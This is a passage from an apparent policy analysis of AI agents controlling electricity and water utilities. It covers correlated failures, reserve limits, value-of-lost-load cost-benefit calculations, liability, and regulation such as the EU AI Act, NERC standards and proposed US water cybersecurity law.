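ENTSO-E also found that some generators changed their output so fast that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching a piece of grid equipment. Agents could cause similar jumps by responding to the same price in the same way. This could happen without an attack or a software fault if many sites used the same model with the same goal.

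For a group of batteries, the size of the combined swing depends on how closely their behaviour matches:

Typical swing of the total = s × √(n × [1 + (n − 1) × r])

Here n is the number of batteries, s is the typical swing of one battery (its standard deviation), and r is the correlation between any two. If 1,000 batteries each typically swing by 0.5 MW, their total typically swings by about 16 MW when they act independently, 159 MW when the correlation is just 0.1, and 500 MW when they all act together. A grid operator who planned for a 16 MW swing would have far too little reserve for one of 159 MW.

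Water systems could all run low on stored water at the same time. If 50 towns used the same agent to schedule pumping and paid the same electricity prices, all 50 tanks might be at 40% on the same evening. A regional power cut would then leave every town short of water within hours, and a region with three mobile generators could help only three of them.

Using several suppliers may not solve this. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen and the insurer Zurich report in *AI Resilience* (2026) that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries. The systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

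*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) gives a reason not to exaggerate the risk of models failing together. On 27,842 test questions, language models agreed far more often than chance (a median score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance level). After Zinner adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the remaining correlation was about zero, so the models had mostly failed together because some questions were hard, not because they shared a hidden flaw.

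That is only partly reassuring for a utility, because a severe storm is a hard problem that reaches every control room in a region at once. Zinner also found that models from the same developer were hardly more likely to fail together than models from different developers, so using two developers does not guarantee that the models will fail independently. Utilities can limit the damage more reliably by controlling what the agents do, such as by giving each battery a random delay, limiting how fast its output may change, and setting different minimum levels for neighbouring towns' tanks.

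### AI that depends on what it helps to run

AI depends on telecommunications and on the power and water supplies it helps to run, and a few companies own much of the computing behind it, as Pendleton and colleagues point out. The advocacy group ARI (2026) argues that existing rules do not adequately manage risks across the whole AI infrastructure sector, and that the United States should designate it as critical infrastructure. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* warns that disruption at data centres could set off cascading failures in other critical systems. These warnings describe a possible chain of events but do not estimate its likelihood.

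Suppose a blackout begins at 6 p.m. The utility's agent runs in a distant data centre that still has power, but the local internet equipment has batteries for only four hours. The agent helps plan the restoration until 10 p.m., when the connection fails. Most customers are still without power, and operators have to continue a plan they did not make. The waterworks loses its agent at the same time, and a tank that was 40% full when the blackout began is empty by 2 a.m. If a local data centre cools its computers with the town's water, it may have to shut down too, even if its generators are working.

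The utility can break this loop by keeping a smaller model on its own computers with a standby generator, installing a satellite link, or making sure that staff can restore the grid from printed procedures. It should test whichever it chooses by running a restoration exercise with every outside connection switched off, to check that recovery doesn't depend on the service it is trying to restore.

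### Telling agents to keep reserves

Supporters of agents can fairly reply to much of this that a reserve is a number engineers can require an agent to maintain. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* offers some theoretical support. It revisits Carlson and Doyle's forest model and finds that a design that avoids total ruin is more robust than one that maximises yield, even when the optimisation is perfect. This is a reason to change an agent's goal as well as improve its forecasts.

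An agent may also add reserve. When a storm is forecast, it can fill tanks and charge batteries at hundreds of sites at once the night before. Operators already do this by hand when they have time. However, this helps only with disturbances that someone can predict, and a storm forecast would not have helped with the blackout in Spain.

Limits are hard to write because an optimiser tends to treat a minimum as a target. Suppose a town's rules require the tank to stay above 50%, but operators have always kept it at about 75% in the evening out of habit. An agent given only the rule will let the tank fall to 50% whenever this saves money, which cuts the evening reserve from 15 hours to 10 without breaking any rule. Before writing limits for an agent, a utility should measure the reserves it actually keeps, including undocumented ones. It also has to consider every kind of reserve, including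 voltage margin, which was the scarce one in Spain.

Managers can also loosen the limits over time. After three years without an incident, a manager may lower the minimum from 50% to 45%, and the agent will follow the new limit. Dobson and colleagues describe this same pressure, which software cannot remove.

The other half of the reply is that agents could speed up restoration enough to make up for a thinner margin. For blackouts of a given size:

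Hours without power per year = blackouts per year × hours to restore power

If heavier loading made large blackouts 40% more frequent, as in the calculation above, restoration would have to take 29% less time to keep total outage time from rising (1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71). The IEA's projected 30–50% reduction in outage times comes from locating faults faster, which is not the main difficulty after a total blackout. Hines and colleagues note that large power stations are hard to start without outside power, so restoration can take many hours even if nothing is damaged. An agent could work out a better order for reconnecting customers, but it could not make a power station start faster. A utility should demonstrate quicker restoration in exercises before relying on it to justify a smaller margin.

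Keeping the reserve can be cheap. Suppose the town requires its 4,000 cubic metre tank to stay at least 70% full instead of 40%. It must then pump 1,200 cubic metres a day in expensive hours instead of cheap ones. If pumping takes 0.2 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre and night-time electricity costs 10 cents less per kilowatt-hour, the larger reserve costs the town $24 a day. The town then has at least 14 hours of supply every evening instead of 8. Whether the six extra hours are worth $24 a day depends on how often the town would need them and how much harm it would suffer without water.

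## How to weigh savings against rare failures

The town's larger water reserve costs $24 a day, or $8,760 a year. If running out of water would do $1 million of harm, the reserve pays for itself as long as it prevents at least one such failure every 114 years. An AI agent presents the same problem in reverse, because it saves money every year but may add a small chance of a very expensive failure. It passes a basic cost-benefit test only if:

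Yearly savings + value of outages avoided > running costs + security costs + (added yearly probability of a failure × cost of that failure)

Each term is the difference between the agent and the best alternative the utility could install, such as better sensors and a conventional optimiser. If an agent could cause several kinds of failure, the utility has to include all of them, even the rarest. A 1% annual chance of a $100 million failure and a 0.1% annual chance of a $1 billion failure each cost $1 million a year on average.

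### What a lost megawatt-hour costs

The value of lost load is an estimate of what a unit of undelivered electricity costs those who needed it. Nobody sells reliability separately, so economists estimate its value indirectly. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), which the consultancy wrote for the Texas grid operator, describes four methods: surveying customers about imagined outages, looking at what they spend on backup power, using economic statistics such as output and energy consumption, and collecting the costs of real outages. Surveys are often the most comprehensive method, but people may not do what they say they would.

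*ICE Calculator 2.0* (Larsen, 2025) describes the main American survey of outage costs, which Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, runs with utilities. Households say whether they would pay a given price for a hypothetical backup service. Businesses add up lost production and restart costs, then subtract savings such as unpaid wages. A 24-hour outage costs households $1.86 per undelivered kilowatt-hour and other customers $38. These figures already affect investments. The California Public Utilities Commission's *SB 884 Project List Data Requirements Guideline* (2025) requires utilities moving to the state's cost-benefit approach to use the calculator.

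Other estimates of the value of lost load vary with the country, the customers and the length of the outage. In the United States, federal regulators let the grid operator MISO raise its value from $3,500 to $10,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) (Cook, 2025, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*). The Australian Energy Regulator's *Values of customer reliability* (2024) gives an average of A$30,000 per MWh, and its *Values of Customer Reliability 2025 Annual Adjustment* (2025) raised that by 3.81% for inflation. For Great Britain, the consultancy NERA prepared its *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* for the network companies' association. The SEM Committee's *Calculation of a single Value of Lost Load within the SEM* (2023) gives the Irish figure.

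| Region | Value per MWh | Type of outage |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | $35,685 | 1 hour |
| Texas | $13,581 | 16 hours |
| MISO | $10,000 | Shortages of less than 4 hours |
| Australia's National Electricity Market | About A$31,100 | Up to 12 hours |
| Great Britain | £23,271 | Headline figure |
| Ireland | €16,464 | 1 hour on a winter evening |

Hansen (2024), in *Recent Shortage Pricing Efforts*, calls MISO's value "a low-end estimate" and explains that it is low because utilities often disconnect homes first in a planned shortage, since homes lose less money than businesses. An outage caused by an agent's mistake would not follow that order. MISO's average for all types of customer is $18,342 per MWh in a 12-hour outage.

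All these figures are uncertain. Brattle's one-hour value for Texas has a 95% confidence interval of roughly $25,000 to $53,000. Adjusted for inflation, the Australian average fell by 39% between 2019 and 2024. The value for very large industrial sites fell from A$142 to A$12 per kilowatt-hour, partly because different companies answered the survey. The new figure is based on only 14 sites.

Measuring outage costs per megawatt-hour (MWh) can also mislead. NERA found that British customers care more about avoiding power cuts in winter, yet the value per MWh of avoiding them is lower then because people use more electricity. A utility should therefore check the cost per customer as well.

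### How much added risk cancels the savings

Suppose an agent saves a utility $5 million a year after running and security costs, but could cause a blackout of 1,000 MW for 24 hours. At MISO's value, the blackout would cost:

1,000 MW × 24 hours × $10,000 per MWh = $240 million

The savings are worth the risk, on average, only if the agent adds less than this to the yearly probability of such a blackout:

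$5 million ÷ $240 million ≈ 2.1%

That is about one blackout every 48 years. The earlier formula for testing a controller gives the evidence needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent's failure rate is lower:

3 ÷ 0.0208 ≈ 144 site-years without a failure

Twelve utilities could collect these 144 site-years in 12 years, but a single failure would raise the requirement to about 228 site-years. The sites also have to be comparable, running the same agent with the same authority on similar grids. In principle, 144 utilities could finish in one year, but if that year had no severe storm, they would learn little about how the agent behaves in one.

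Utilities would also have to work out which blackouts the agent caused. If the grid already had a 2% yearly chance of a blackout this large, about three would happen in 144 site-years even if the agent caused none. Without good records of what the agent did, nobody could tell those from the ones it caused.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of the blackout | Added yearly probability that cancels the savings | Failure-free site-years needed |
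|---|---|---|---|
| None | $240 million | 2.1% | 144 |
| The agent saves $1 million, not $5 million | $240 million | 0.42% | 720 |
| Each MWh is worth $18,342 | $440 million | 1.1% | 264 |
| Only homes lose power ($1,860 per MWh) | $45 million | 11% | 27 |
| Only businesses lose power ($38,000 per MWh) | $912 million | 0.55% | 547 |
| Power returns after 4 hours | $40 million | 12.5% | 24 |
| The blackout reaches 10,000 MW | $2.4 billion | 0.21% | 1,440 |

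Doubling the size of the blackout has the same effect on the estimate as doubling its length or the value of each MWh, so the most uncertain assumption matters most. For a typical mix of customers, the value of lost load is probably uncertain by a factor of two or three. The size of the blackout could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because cascading failures are rare and vary enormously in size. The agent's failure rate is even more uncertain. A utility would therefore learn more from studying how far a bad command could spread than from another customer survey on the value of lost load.

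Avoided outages can also change the result. If ordinary faults prevent a utility from delivering 2,000 MWh a year, and AI cuts this by 30%, customers gain $6 million a year at MISO's value per MWh, more than the $5 million in savings. But if an advisory tool could bring the same gain by locating faults faster, the utility should not count that gain as a benefit of giving the agent control.

### What the sum leaves out

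Deaths and illness are the most serious omission. Larsen says households' outage costs are often a matter of inconvenience, and a survey about backup service is a poor way to value the life of someone who depends on a ventilator. Suppose the 24-hour blackout also killed 20 people, and planners valued each death prevented at $10 million. The cost would rise to $440 million, and an added probability of 1.1% would be enough to cancel the savings.

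Brattle notes that poorer households may be willing to pay less for reliability because they can afford less. A planner who used a separate value for each district would therefore find it cheapest to put poor districts at risk. Using one value for every household would avoid this, but the average could still be wrong. A water utility would need a different estimate that covered fires that crews could not put out and illness from contamination.

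Some losses grow faster than the length of the outage. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Value of Network Resilience 2024* (2024) found that customers' costs rise in steps, for example when food spoils after 12 to 36 hours or a septic tank fills up. The regulator therefore counts hours 12 to 24 of an outage at twice the usual value for homes and 1.5 times for businesses. In the example, this would raise the cost from $240 million to between $300 million and $360 million. The regulator chose these multiples under time pressure and plans to replace them.

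Longer outages do not always cost more per day, however. In *A Method to estimate the economy-wide consequences…*, Sue Wing, Larsen and colleagues (2025) asked customers of an Illinois utility how they would cope with a long blackout, then used the answers in an economic model. Berkeley Lab reports that the region would lose $1.8 billion of output in a one-day blackout, $3.7 billion in three days and $15.2 billion in 14 days. The average daily loss falls from $1.8 billion to about $1.1 billion. One likely reason is that businesses adapt, for instance by renting generators or moving production. The Australian regulator similarly counts business losses at half the usual value after three days.

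But economic output does not measure all the harm. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) starts with the value of lost load and estimates ten cost factors for households, because that standard figure misses some harms of long outages. The Star's *Why power outages do more economic damage than we think* (2026) reports a similar criticism from the research organisation RMI. It cites a finding that business interruption after Hurricanes Sandy and Harvey cost 800–900% more than property damage. That comparison shows interruption is expensive, but it does not show how much of the cost the value of lost load misses.

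Failures at many sites at once can cost more than the same failures spread over several years. Suppose 50 utilities each face a 1% yearly chance of the $240 million blackout. If each blackout costs the same, the average loss is $120 million a year whether the utilities fail separately or all together. But utilities that fail together may have no neighbours able to lend them repair crews. If that doubled the length and cost of each blackout, the average loss would double to $240 million a year.

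Past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones when attackers can cause failures. An attack, unlike a storm, might become more likely as more utilities install an agent, because each new customer makes the agent a more valuable target. After 144 site-years without an attack, the utilities would know only that nobody had succeeded so far. They can still reduce the damage a successful attacker could do, which might also make the agent a less attractive target.

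Finally, the probability may be impossible to estimate. If experts' estimates of the agent's added yearly risk ranged from 0.01% to 5%, the expected yearly loss would range from $24,000 to $12 million, and $5 million of savings might or might not cover it. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the savings exceed the expected loss only if the agent causes fewer than one such blackout every 48 years on average. A manager who installs the agent can be asked for evidence that the risk is that low.

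### Expected value or a limit on the worst outcome

Supporters of expected value say the utility should choose the option with the best average result. Over many utilities and many years, gains and losses tend towards their averages, so any other rule is likely to leave customers worse off in total. The method also counts the harm an agent prevents. If an agent added a 1% yearly chance of a blackout but removed a 2% chance of an equally bad one, refusing it would make blackouts more common.

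An average gain is less reassuring to a community that could not recover from a large loss. A small region with a 1.9% yearly chance of losing $240 million would still come out $440,000 a year ahead on average, but a single failure could ruin it. A large country could absorb that loss more easily, unless the same agent failed in many regions at once. The probabilities used in the calculation may also be guesses, and much of the expected loss may come from blackouts larger than any on record.

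The alternative is a precautionary limit, which rules out any option with too high a chance of catastrophe, however much it saves. Its supporters argue that money saved on electricity bills cannot make up for deaths, and that people should not face a catastrophic risk they never accepted. Engineers already apply such limits in part, since the N-1 rule holds whether or not the spare capacity pays for itself that year.

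Someone has to choose where to set a precautionary limit, and a limit of 1,000 MW would treat blackouts of 999 and 1,001 MW very differently. If people apply the limit only to new technology, they may keep an old system that is more dangerous. A limit on the probability of catastrophe also requires an estimate of that probability, which nobody can make.

Limiting the damage from a failure instead of its probability avoids this last problem. If engineers arranged the grid so that the agent's worst command could black out only 100 MW, a 24-hour failure would cost $24 million. The agent could then add a yearly failure risk of up to 21% before its savings disappeared, and about 14 failure-free site-years would be enough evidence. Engineers can check such a cap without knowing how often the agent fails, although they have to allow for cascades and for other agents from the same supplier.

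The two approaches therefore work best together. A utility can first cap the damage at a level the community could recover from, then use expected value to choose among the options that remain. If it cannot enforce a cap, it should not rely on a favourable expected value based on a guessed probability.

### Testing each step in authority

An agent's total savings can hide a bad decision about what authority to give it. In the invented figures below, the $5 million is split among three steps, and every failure causes the same $240 million blackout.

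| Step | Added yearly savings, after costs | Added risk that cancels them | Assumed added risk | Average yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no agent to advisory use | $3.5 million | 1.5% | 0.2% | Gain of $3.02 million |
| From advisory use to supervisory control | $1.4 million | 0.58% | 0.4% | Gain of $0.44 million |
| From supervisory to direct control | $0.1 million | 0.04% | 0.3% | Loss of $0.62 million |
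| All three together | $5 million | 2.1% | 0.9% | Gain of $2.84 million |

The whole package passes the test, but the utility would do better to stop at supervisory control and gain $3.46 million. The last step also needs far more evidence, because showing that its added risk is below 0.04% would take 7,200 site-years without a failure.

Advisory use will often be the easiest to justify, but it still carries some risk because operators sometimes accept bad advice. Software can also cause expensive errors without controlling equipment. Energy Central's *Power producers ask FERC to reverse MISO's $280M capacity auction 'adjustment'* describes a coding error in ordinary software that distorted MISO's reserve calculations and led to a $280 million correction. The correction moved money between companies and did not cut off anyone's power, so a utility should not count the full amount as a loss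 to society.

For supervisory control, whether the savings justify the risk depends heavily on how much damage the AI could do. At the French wastewater plants, the AI saved an average of about €3,000 a year in practice, after paying for the system. If its worst mistake would cost €100,000, an added yearly risk of 3% would cancel the savings. Ruling out that risk would take 100 failure-free site-years, which the 139 plants with AI could collect in about nine months. If the worst mistake would cost €10 million, they would need 10,000 failure-free site-years, which would take 72 years. Small plants with firm limits on the AI are therefore a good place to gather evidence, but their record would not justify giving the same AI control of a large plant where a mistake could do much more harm.

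Direct control is justified only if its savings beyond those of supervisory control outweigh its extra risk. Where a conventional controller can carry out the AI's targets quickly and well, direct control may save almost nothing more. The Japanese distillation column was an exception because conventional controllers had failed at the task. A water utility considering direct control of its chlorine pumps would need to identify a task that its existing controllers similarly can't do, and then show that separate equipment would stop a dangerous dose before it reached the pipes.

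## Who bears the cost of failure, and what the rules require

A utility deciding whether to install an AI agent will mostly weigh its own gains and losses. If it keeps much of the savings while customers bear most of the losses from an outage, it can profit from an agent that leaves customers worse off. Binding rules could correct this, but few yet deal with AI. The European Union's main requirements don't apply until December 2027, and the United States has no general cybersecurity standard for water systems.

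### Who gains and who loses

In much of the United States, regulators set a private utility's prices to cover its expected costs plus a return on its investment. If an agent cuts those costs, the utility keeps the savings until the next price review, when they pass to customers. Many regulators adjust bills for fuel costs more often, so customers receive savings on fuel sooner and the utility has less reason to pursue them. After a failure, the utility can often recover its repair costs from customers, unless the regulator finds that it acted imprudently. A town that owns its waterworks has no shareholders, so its residents receive the savings and bear the losses.

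Customers can rarely recover what an outage costs them. Many American states let utilities limit their liability to gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than ordinary negligence. A jury found the utility Con Edison grossly negligent in New York City's 1977 blackout. But in Strauss v. Belle Realty (1985), the state's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who fell on his building's dark stairs during the blackout. The landlord, rather than the tenant, bought the electricity for the stairs, and the court feared that unlimited claims could ruin the utility.

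The supplier's contract often limits its liability as well, commonly to about a year's fees. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It will let people claim for injuries and damaged property without proving negligence, but a shop whose only loss was a day's sales could not use it.

In the earlier example, a utility's agent saves $5 million a year but could cause a $240 million blackout. Suppose price regulation splits the savings equally between the utility and its customers. After a blackout, the regulator orders $10 million in bill credits, and the supplier refunds one year's fee of $1 million, of which $0.5 million is normally profit.

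| Party | Gain in a normal year | Loss in the blackout | Added yearly probability that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | $2.5 million | $230 million | 1.1% |
| Utility | $2.5 million | $9 million | 28% |
| Supplier | $0.5 million | $1 million | 50% |

If the agent added a 10% yearly chance of this blackout, on average the utility would still gain a net $1.6 million a year, while customers would lose $20.5 million. The calculation leaves out the blame managers would face, which may make them more cautious than the money alone would.

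Insurance could help if insurers charged less for well-protected agents. But an insurer that covers the utility's $9 million loss has little reason to care about the $230 million its customers lose. Insurers are also wary of losses that strike many clients at once. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

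A regulator could instead charge the utility for every megawatt-hour it fails to deliver, whatever the cause. The utility would then have no reason to blame the weather for an agent's mistake. Great Britain's regulator already rewards or penalises local network companies according to their customers' interruptions. At $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the utility in the example would lose $23 million after the supplier's refund, and an added outage probability of 11%, still ten times the customers' figure, would cancel its gain. Charging the full $240 million could bankrupt the utility, and customers might have to pay for its rescue. Financial penalties therefore can't replace rules about how a utility tests and limits an agent.

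### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers, usually the developers, must manage the system's risks, document it and design it for human oversight. Operators must keep its logs and assign competent people to supervise it. Providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it.

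These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| AI system | Date the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Safety components in energy and water supply | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| The same, if already on the market by then | Only after a substantial modification |
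| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI in products under certain other EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

The exemption for existing systems gives companies a reason to rush deployment. A private company could install an agent in November 2027 and avoid duties that would apply to an identical product launched two months later. Replacing the agent's underlying model might end the exemption, depending on whether authorities consider that a substantial modification.

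Much also depends on what counts as a safety component. The amended law excludes AI used solely for purposes such as optimising performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If the invented town relied on its pump agent to keep enough water for firefighters, the agent could count as a safety component even though its purpose was to save money. If a PLC and a separate float switch protected that reserve whatever the agent did, the town could reasonably argue that the agent was not a safety component. This gives operators a legal reason to install independent safeguards.

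The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, are narrower. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an AI system is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and the government has formally designated its operator as critical. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small town's utility. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

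The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system as high-risk, for example, but not a demand forecast used to optimise a grid. A forecast of grid imbalances isn't high-risk either. The Commission accepts that an error in that forecast could affect the grid's stability, but sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm. An agent that redispatched generators based on the forecast might create that link.

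Two of the examples are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. Many advisory agents would fit both descriptions. Human oversight does not by itself prevent a high-risk classification (Advant Nctm, *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

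A utility that turns a general-purpose assistant into a high-risk system can become its legal provider. The original developer must then share documentation and known ways the system fails, unless it had clearly ruled out such use. A utility should therefore read the developer's terms before building anything.

### Grid standards in North America

NERC's reliability standards for the American grid have been binding since 2007, and a company can be fined more than $1 million a day for a violation. The standards apply to the bulk grid, roughly equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, while states regulate most local distribution.

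Several of these standards would affect an agent, though they were not written for AI. Whatever software they use, grid operators must staff their real-time control positions with certified people and keep the grid within its limits. The security standards cover computers whose failure or misuse could harm the bulk grid within 15 minutes. Owners must restrict access to these computers, control changes to them and consider risks from suppliers. An agent that redispatched generators would probably be covered, but one that only reviewed the next day's outages might not be, even though bad advice from it could leave the grid short of capacity the following afternoon.

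The standards contain no requirements specifically for AI agents. They set no acceptable error rate, require no tests of an agent in unfamiliar conditions, and do not limit how much work a certified operator may leave to software. A control room could meet the staffing rule even if its operators approved every plan within five seconds.

### Disclosure in New York and advice in Britain

As a first step, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry on 17 September 2026 into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, as Walton reported. Utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and whether each model is generative or more traditional, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, and National Grid, one of the state's largest utilities, said it would comply.

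The type of model a system uses is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. "Generative AI for outage management" could describe a program that summarises repair notes or an agent that opens breakers. The commission would learn more by also asking what each system is allowed to change without a person's approval and what would stop a bad command.

Arizona's regulator, the Arizona Corporation Commission, opened a similar inquiry in March, but it only asked utilities to take part. Its *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) emphasises the benefits of AI more than the risks and promises a workshop by the end of the year.

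Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. Ofgem asks companies to use AI safely, securely, fairly and sustainably, with controls that match the risk. Like the joint guidance from CISA and its partners, the guidance creates no new duties. Companies are still bound by their licences and cybersecurity law, so a network company remains responsible for its service whether a person or an AI agent makes a mistake.

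### Why American water has weaker rules

American water utilities have no equivalent of NERC's security standards. In 2023 the EPA tried to strengthen their cybersecurity by reinterpreting existing regulations, but it withdrew the new requirement after industry opposition and legal challenges (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*). The EPA can still act in emergencies, and it can require risk assessments and emergency plans from systems serving more than 3,300 people. About 45,000 systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, so that requirement doesn't cover them.

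Many of these small utilities couldn't meet a demanding standard without help. Willson (2026), in *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, describes tiny budgets, very few staff and price-sensitive customers. In one of the July attacks, hackers shut down the controls of the treatment plant and well in Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people. Officials asked residents to save water until the system was back online hours later.

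### Proposals after the 2026 attacks

The main proposed law is the Water Cyber Shield Act. Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in August 2026, and the Senate referred it to a committee (U.S. Congress, *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, 2026). The EPA would set cybersecurity standards that vary with a system's size and risk, inspect a sample of systems each year and order corrections, according to a summary from Schiff's office (*Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, 2026). Publicly owned systems would also have to report cyber incidents.

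The bill would authorise $300 million for drinking water and $300 million for wastewater, with priority for smaller and more exposed systems. Split equally among the country's roughly 150,000 water and wastewater providers, the combined $600 million would come to about $4,000 each, far too little to hire anyone. The money would go further if it paid for specialists shared among providers.

The bill would do more to protect against attacks on an agent than against the agent's own mistakes. The risk assessments it requires would cover cyber risks to "electronic, computer, or other automated systems". A town could meet that requirement by protecting its agent from hackers without testing whether the agent lets the tank run too low.

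Republicans and the industry have long resisted federal mandates. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee considering the bill, told Willson that utilities need more resources. The American Water Works Association, an industry group, says it would prefer an independent organisation to write minimum requirements under EPA oversight. NERC writes standards under FERC's oversight in a similar way. This arrangement would involve people who know how waterworks operate, but utilities might also use their influence to keep the requirements weak.

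Other efforts help utilities without imposing new duties on them. A House bill would renew EPA technology grants for small and disadvantaged water systems (Rep. Cisneros's office, *Rep. Cisneros Introduces Legislation to Reauthorize Water Resilience and Cybersecurity Funding*, 2026). Kramer and colleagues describe a pilot in Texas in which private companies check utilities for weaknesses for free, and SecurityWeek reports that a new Water Watch Center will assist utilities with few resources. Such help could remove exposed modems quickly, but it would leave open how much authority an agent should have.

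### Would existing rules make operators account for an agent?

The table applies the rules of December 2026 to four invented operators.

| Operator and agent | Main binding duties | What no AI-specific rule yet requires |
|---|---|---|
| US transmission operator; agent redispatches generators | Certified staff, security controls, grid kept within limits | Evidence of how often the agent makes dangerous errors |
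| New York utility; agent switches local power lines | General duty to provide safe service; twice-yearly AI reports | Tests before the agent gets control |
| US town of 3,000 people; agent sets pump start marks | Drinking-water quality standards | Any assessment of the agent |
| Large EU water company; agent acts as a safety component | General safety and cybersecurity law | The AI Act's risk management and logs, until December 2027 |

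Utilities can reply that they are already held responsible for results. A utility whose water becomes unsafe has broken the law whatever software it used, and a regulator can penalise a company that installed an untested agent. These rules work well for small, frequent failures, because operators learn from each penalty, but much less well for a rare blackout that costs more than the operator could pay. Regulators also need records to show that the agent was at fault, and a utility that faces a penalty has little reason to keep them voluntarily.

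### Delay and the advantage of size

New rules would also have costs. A six-month delay to review the agent that saves $5 million a year would lose $2.5 million in savings. The review would still pay for itself if it prevented at least one $240 million blackout in every 96 such reviews. The same review would be a waste for a tool that only searches manuals.

The objection that rules favour large utilities is harder to answer. Suppose AI saves each plant €3,000 a year, as it does at the average French wastewater plant, and compliance costs an operator €50,000 a year however many plants it has. A company with 139 plants would pay about €360 for each and keep most of the savings. A town with one plant would lose €47,000 a year, so it would not buy the AI.

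Regulators can reduce this disadvantage by making suppliers do the expensive work once, such as running offline tests and publishing the results for all their customers. Each town would then check only its own limits and safeguards. Duties should also increase with an agent's authority and the damage it could do. An advisory tool might need only an entry in a register, while an agent that sets targets would need proof that separate equipment enforces its limits.

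Fifty towns with small utilities could all rely on one agent and share its faults. A size threshold should therefore count all the customers or generating capacity that a supplier's agents can affect, not just those of each utility. Exempting small utilities altogether would be simpler, but it would ignore this shared risk.
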